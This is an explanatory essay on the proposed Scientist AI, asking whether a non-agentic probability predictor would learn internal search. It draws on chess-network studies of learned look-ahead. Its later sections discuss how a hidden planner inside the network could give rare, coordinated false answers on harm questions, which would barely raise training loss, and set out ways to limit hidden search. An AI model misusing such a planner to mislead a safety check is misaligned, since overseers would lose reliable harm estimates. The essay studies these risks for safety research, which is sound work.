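Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Its central component, a neural network called the Predictor, takes a question with some context and returns a probability. The Predictor is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed data set and a prior that favours simple explanations. The training rules forbid rewarding it for what happens after people use its answers. Because it can always report an honest 80% instead of computing further, it may seem not to need internal search, the step-by-step comparison of options that planning also requires.

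### Finite compute in the 2025 proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Exact averaging takes too much computation. To calculate the probability of rain from wet grass, for example, a reasoner would have to add up every other kind of weather, every possible state of the sprinklers and so on. A neural network therefore learns to approximate the sum. This is called *amortised inference*, because the network does most of the computation once, during training, and then needs only a quick pass for each answer.

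The world model can generate as many training examples as the developers can use, so computation rather than data limits the inference machine's accuracy. With more computation, its answers should converge to the correct probabilities. Until then, part of the network's uncertainty comes from limited computation, which the 2025 paper calls "computational uncertainty". The paper proposes putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities, so that a safety check can apply a stricter threshold when an interval is wide.

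A small computing budget also changes which theories the system uses. Quantum physics explains molecules in principle, but the inference machine can't work out its consequences for large ones, so the system would use approximate theories from chemistry instead. Predictor B does something similar when it rounds the factors instead of multiplying them.

Besides quick passes, Bengio and colleagues suggest spending extra computation when a question arrives, by generating explanations, arguments and proofs that improve the answer. They would train the generator to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the predicted probability. This is close to rewarding information gain, but lower stated uncertainty doesn't always mean lower loss. The hasty predictor that puts 0.999 on its answers has a higher loss than B, yet a reward based only on stated uncertainty would favor it. The 2025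 design also requires the statements in an explanation to be coherent with each other, which should rule out some bad explanations.

### What the 2026 paper assumes and proves

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when the Predictor's probability Q equals the posterior P on every query, and positive otherwise. They then assume that, as training continues, Q comes within a shrinking distance of P on all but a vanishing share of queries. That share is measured over the queries people put to the system after training, which may differ from the training queries.

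From this assumption they prove that the Predictor has *epistemic caution*, meaning that confident answers the posterior doesn't support become vanishingly rare. The Predictor fails at level ρ on a query if Q is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while P is more than ρ away from the same end. If ρ is 0.1, for example, it fails when it gives more than 0.95 to something whose posterior probability is below 0.90. The proof is short because every such failure requires a gap of more than 0.05 between Q and P, and the assumption implies that gaps of that size are vanishingly rare.

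The guarantee holds only on average over queries and only in the limit. Bengio and colleagues note that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. They respond to the objection that exact inference is intractable by saying that their accuracy claims are asymptotic, and that a deployed system should use conservative margins and abstain when its uncertainty is large. They leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

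Caution is a one-sided requirement. The posterior for a multiplication question is 0 or 1, because the answer follows by deduction. Predictor A, which always gives 0.5, never fails the requirement at ρ = 0.1, and neither does B. The hasty predictor fails it on the 10% of questions it gets wrong.

Convergence requires much more. B differs from the posterior by 0.2 on four questions in five and by 0.8 on the fifth. If multiplication keeps a fixed share of the deployment queries, a Predictor that hedged like B would violate the convergence assumption however long it trained. The 2026 paper also argues that, for observable statements whose truth follows from the data, the Predictor can approach the posterior's true-or-false answers with enough data and computation. So the proof of caution applies to a predictor that has already replaced nearly all such hedges with answers. It doesn't show that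 a predictor with too little computation will hedge well or keep hedging.

### The reassuring argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting hedges instead of search has three steps:

1. A predictor with limited computation can hedge instead of working out the answer.
2. A calibrated hedge is honest.
3. Training for honest probabilities therefore need not build internal search.

The first step depends on the training objective. Minimising the average distance between Q and P would meet the 2026 requirement, because that distance is zero only at the posterior. But like the distance penalty for rain forecasts, this objective rewards exaggeration, so it would train a predictor that has only the rounding clue to report certainty. Log loss and squared error would both train it to report 0.8. A limited predictor therefore hedges honestly only under an objective that is proper for predictors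 that can't reach the posterior, and the 2026 requirement doesn't include this condition.

The second step fits the definition in the 2026 paper, where "honest" means "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic" and allows for mistakes due to limited computation. But B is calibrated only for the pool of questions it trained on. If people ask it questions whose thresholds lie closer to the true product, so that the clue is right only 60% of the time, B's 0.8 is overconfident. Its loss rises to 1.122 bits, of which 0.151 are miscalibration, and it does worse than A. Predictor D still has a loss of zero, because it finishes the calculation and the result is correct wherever the threshold lies.

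The third step moves from what a predictor can do to what training will produce. Nothing forces a network to search, but finishing the calculation would still remove B's grouping term. How much this lowers the average loss depends on how common such questions are. Training will produce a network that finishes the calculation only if the network has capacity that wouldn't lower the loss more if used elsewhere, and if some partial version of the calculation already lowers the loss, so that gradient descent can build on it.

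Computation can't remove the posterior's own entropy, so that entropy adds nothing to the reward for computing further. The incentive to compute is therefore strongest for things like proofs, programs and games, where the available information determines the answer.

Two features of Scientist AI would strengthen this incentive. Its developers plan to use as large a network as they can afford, which makes capacity less scarce. They also require that training give non-negligible weight to questions about harm, because the system's safety check depends on them. Predicting whether an action will cause harm can require working out what an attacker or a company would do next. If such questions made up 5% of training and looking further ahead saved 0.2 bits on each, the reward averaged over all training questions would be 0.01 bits. That is about 14 times the reward for finishing multiplications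 that make up one question in a thousand.

### Chess without outside search

Chess engines normally examine many possible continuations before choosing a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this search a network could learn from prediction training alone. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They trained transformers to predict which of 128 bands each estimate fell into, using log loss with slightly blurred labels.

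The largest network had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. To choose a move, it rated each legal move separately and took the best. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Memory can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in its puzzle test had appeared in training. (The network did get some help. When its top five moves all looked more than 99% certain to win, and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them.)

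*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a study of the transformers used in the engine Leela Chess Zero, describes this work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used the same approach with the newer Stockfish 17.

Distillation didn't close the gap to engines that search. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included networks with and without outside search:

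| Network, and the searching engine compared with it | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer, and the Stockfish that labelled its data | 2299 | 2711 | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| Leela's move-choosing network, and Leela with 400 simulations per move | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network, and AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |

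Under the standard rating formula, a 412-point gap means the transformer would score about 9% against its teacher, counting a draw as half a win.

Depth mattered too. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with equal numbers of parameters. Those with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. This would make sense if the networks calculated in steps, one layer after another, but deeper networks can have other advantages, so the scores alone don't show that the networks were searching.

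### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the inside of a similar network, Leela's move-choosing network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It learned to predict the results of searches that an earlier network had guided. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

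Leela represents each square of the board separately, so the researchers could replace the network's internal activity at one square with its activity for a slightly altered board. This had an unusually large effect at the square where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity there lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an average effect of 0.55.

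They also found a component that passes information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read the player's next move from the network's internal activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when applied to an untrained network.

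These results concern one line of play in selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues use "search" only for comparing several lines, which they did not test. Cruz (2025) studied this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles that offered an alternative line. Interfering with the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, as expected if it considers both. Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh counting both sides' moves, though the signal there was weak. How the network looked ahead varied greatly with the type of position.

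A network can also find the right move by looking ahead and still output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity in Leela's intermediate layers into move probabilities. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally, but later layers favoured safer-looking moves. When the researchers pushed the network away from this preference, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. The training target would have put almost all the weight on the right move, so these errors did not serve the training objective.

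A vague or wrong output from an honest predictor doesn't prove that the network did no search. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that a Predictor's hidden layers may hold deductions that its answers don't reveal. Their definition of epistemic caution doesn't count this as a failure.

Chess is an unusually favourable case for internal search. Every training example was a chess position, many of the labels depended on looking ahead, and the networks could start with simple rules of thumb and improve gradually. A general predictor would see chess only occasionally. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, the general language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of the puzzles, while a chess transformer with only 9 million parameters solved 88.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, but the result is what one would expect if rarely used skills got little capacity. The chess studies show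 that prediction training can build look-ahead into a network of fixed depth, but not how often it would do so in a general predictor.

### Is calculation the same as pursuing a goal?

One could reply that internal search is harmless in itself. Predictor D multiplies numbers and has no goals. A network can work out White's best move in order to predict the game, and it can work out Black's equally well. Bengio and colleagues base their design on the difference between predicting what agents do and acting to bring something about. Their training rules don't reward an answer for its effects, and the Predictor keeps no memory between queries in which it could store a plan.

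The 2025 paper also argues that an inference network always has less computation than it could use, so a secret plan would take computation away from its predictions and raise its loss. In the world model, a theory that needs 10 extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts with a prior probability 1,024 times lower.

This reply is right that calculation is not a goal, but the argument from scarcity is weaker if the network contains a planner. A predictor that has to forecast skilled chess players, companies or hackers may need general machinery for comparing plans. More accurate predictions then justify most of the network capacity that machinery takes up, and using it for another purpose requires only the extra parts that direct it at a different target. Extra computing power meant to make the system more accurate also leaves more room for those parts.

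Training still doesn't reward misusing the planner, and false answers raise the loss, but the increase can be tiny if they are rare. Suppose that on one query in a million, a Predictor gives a harmful outcome a probability of 0.01 when the posterior is 0.9. The KL divergence on that query is 5.5 bits, but it adds only 0.0000055 bits to the average. Giving questions about harm more weight in training would increase this figure.

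The 2026 paper meets the worry about a hidden optimiser with a different argument, which doesn't depend on the absence of search. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many coordinated false answers, and prove that

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that fraction. They argue that both are small, because few patterns of error would serve a particular harmful plan and no training signal points towards those patterns. The theorem assumes that C exists. In practice, nobody can compute C or R directly. Testing can show that a proposed value of R is too low, but can't certify that it is right.

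Bengio and colleagues imagine a safety check on a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 10,000 false judgments, 100 for each of 100 users. If each had a probability of 1/100 and they were independent, the chance of them all would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence matters here because a planner would be a shared part of the network, used in many judgments. If a single fault in it caused all 10,000 errors, their joint probability would be the probability of that fault. The fault would still have to favour the harmful plan every time, which may be very unlikely, but we can't work out how unlikely by multiplying 10,000 separate probabilities.

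### Ways to limit hidden search

Developers could restrict the number of layers so that a single pass can perform fewer steps, but this reduces accuracy on questions that need a long calculation. In the chess comparison, going from 16 layers to 2 lowered puzzle accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Leela's 15 layers were enough for look-ahead, so a limit low enough to prevent look-ahead would probably make the predictor much weaker on other questions too.

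Keeping no memory between queries, as the 2026 design requires, makes long plans harder but also deprives the predictor of useful information. The chess transformer by Ruoss and colleagues received only the current position, so it couldn't detect that a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. In winning positions, it sometimes switched between different ways to win and so risked not winning.

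A penalty on computation would make some hedges permanent. If finishing a multiplication added a penalty of 0.8 bits, B's total of 0.722 bits would beat D's 0.8, and further training would not change that. The lost accuracy is the full 0.722 bits per question. The penalty also conflicts with the 2026 requirement that the objective have its minimum at the posterior, since the best predictor under the penalty does not reach the posterior.

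Developers could also leave questions that require planning out of the training mix. This removes the direct reward for planning, but the Predictor may then give vague or miscalibrated answers when people ask such questions anyway. This approach also can't extend to the questions about harm that the safety check needs, where developers have to choose between a network that learns to look ahead and a safety check that misses dangers several steps away.

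Both papers prefer to put much of the search where people can inspect it. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that would help to answer a query. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages the resulting answers. For the question whether 4,817 × 9,236 is greater than 44.3 million, the rounding clue gives yes a probability of only 0.2. Suppose the Explainer proposes "4,817 × 9,236 = 44,489,812" and the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.98. If it falls back on the clue when the statement is false, the probability of yes becomes

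0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.984

and the loss on this question falls from 2.322 bits to 0.023. Anyone can check the statement that made the difference. Outside code can also run programs or look things up, as long as this serves to improve the current prediction.

Visible search need not reduce accuracy, and in chess it helped considerably, adding 566 rating points to Leela with 400 simulations per move. Its main drawback is the computation it takes each time someone asks a question. But if developers train the network on the results of an outside search, the network can still learn to search internally. Leela's network learned to look ahead this way, and amortised inference likewise moves work from the moment of answering into the network's weights. In the 2026 design, the Explainer's statements also contribute to the Predictor's training gradient. Developers could leave the results of long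 searches out of training, but the Predictor's quick answers would then stay less accurate, and people would have to run the slow search whenever they needed a better answer.
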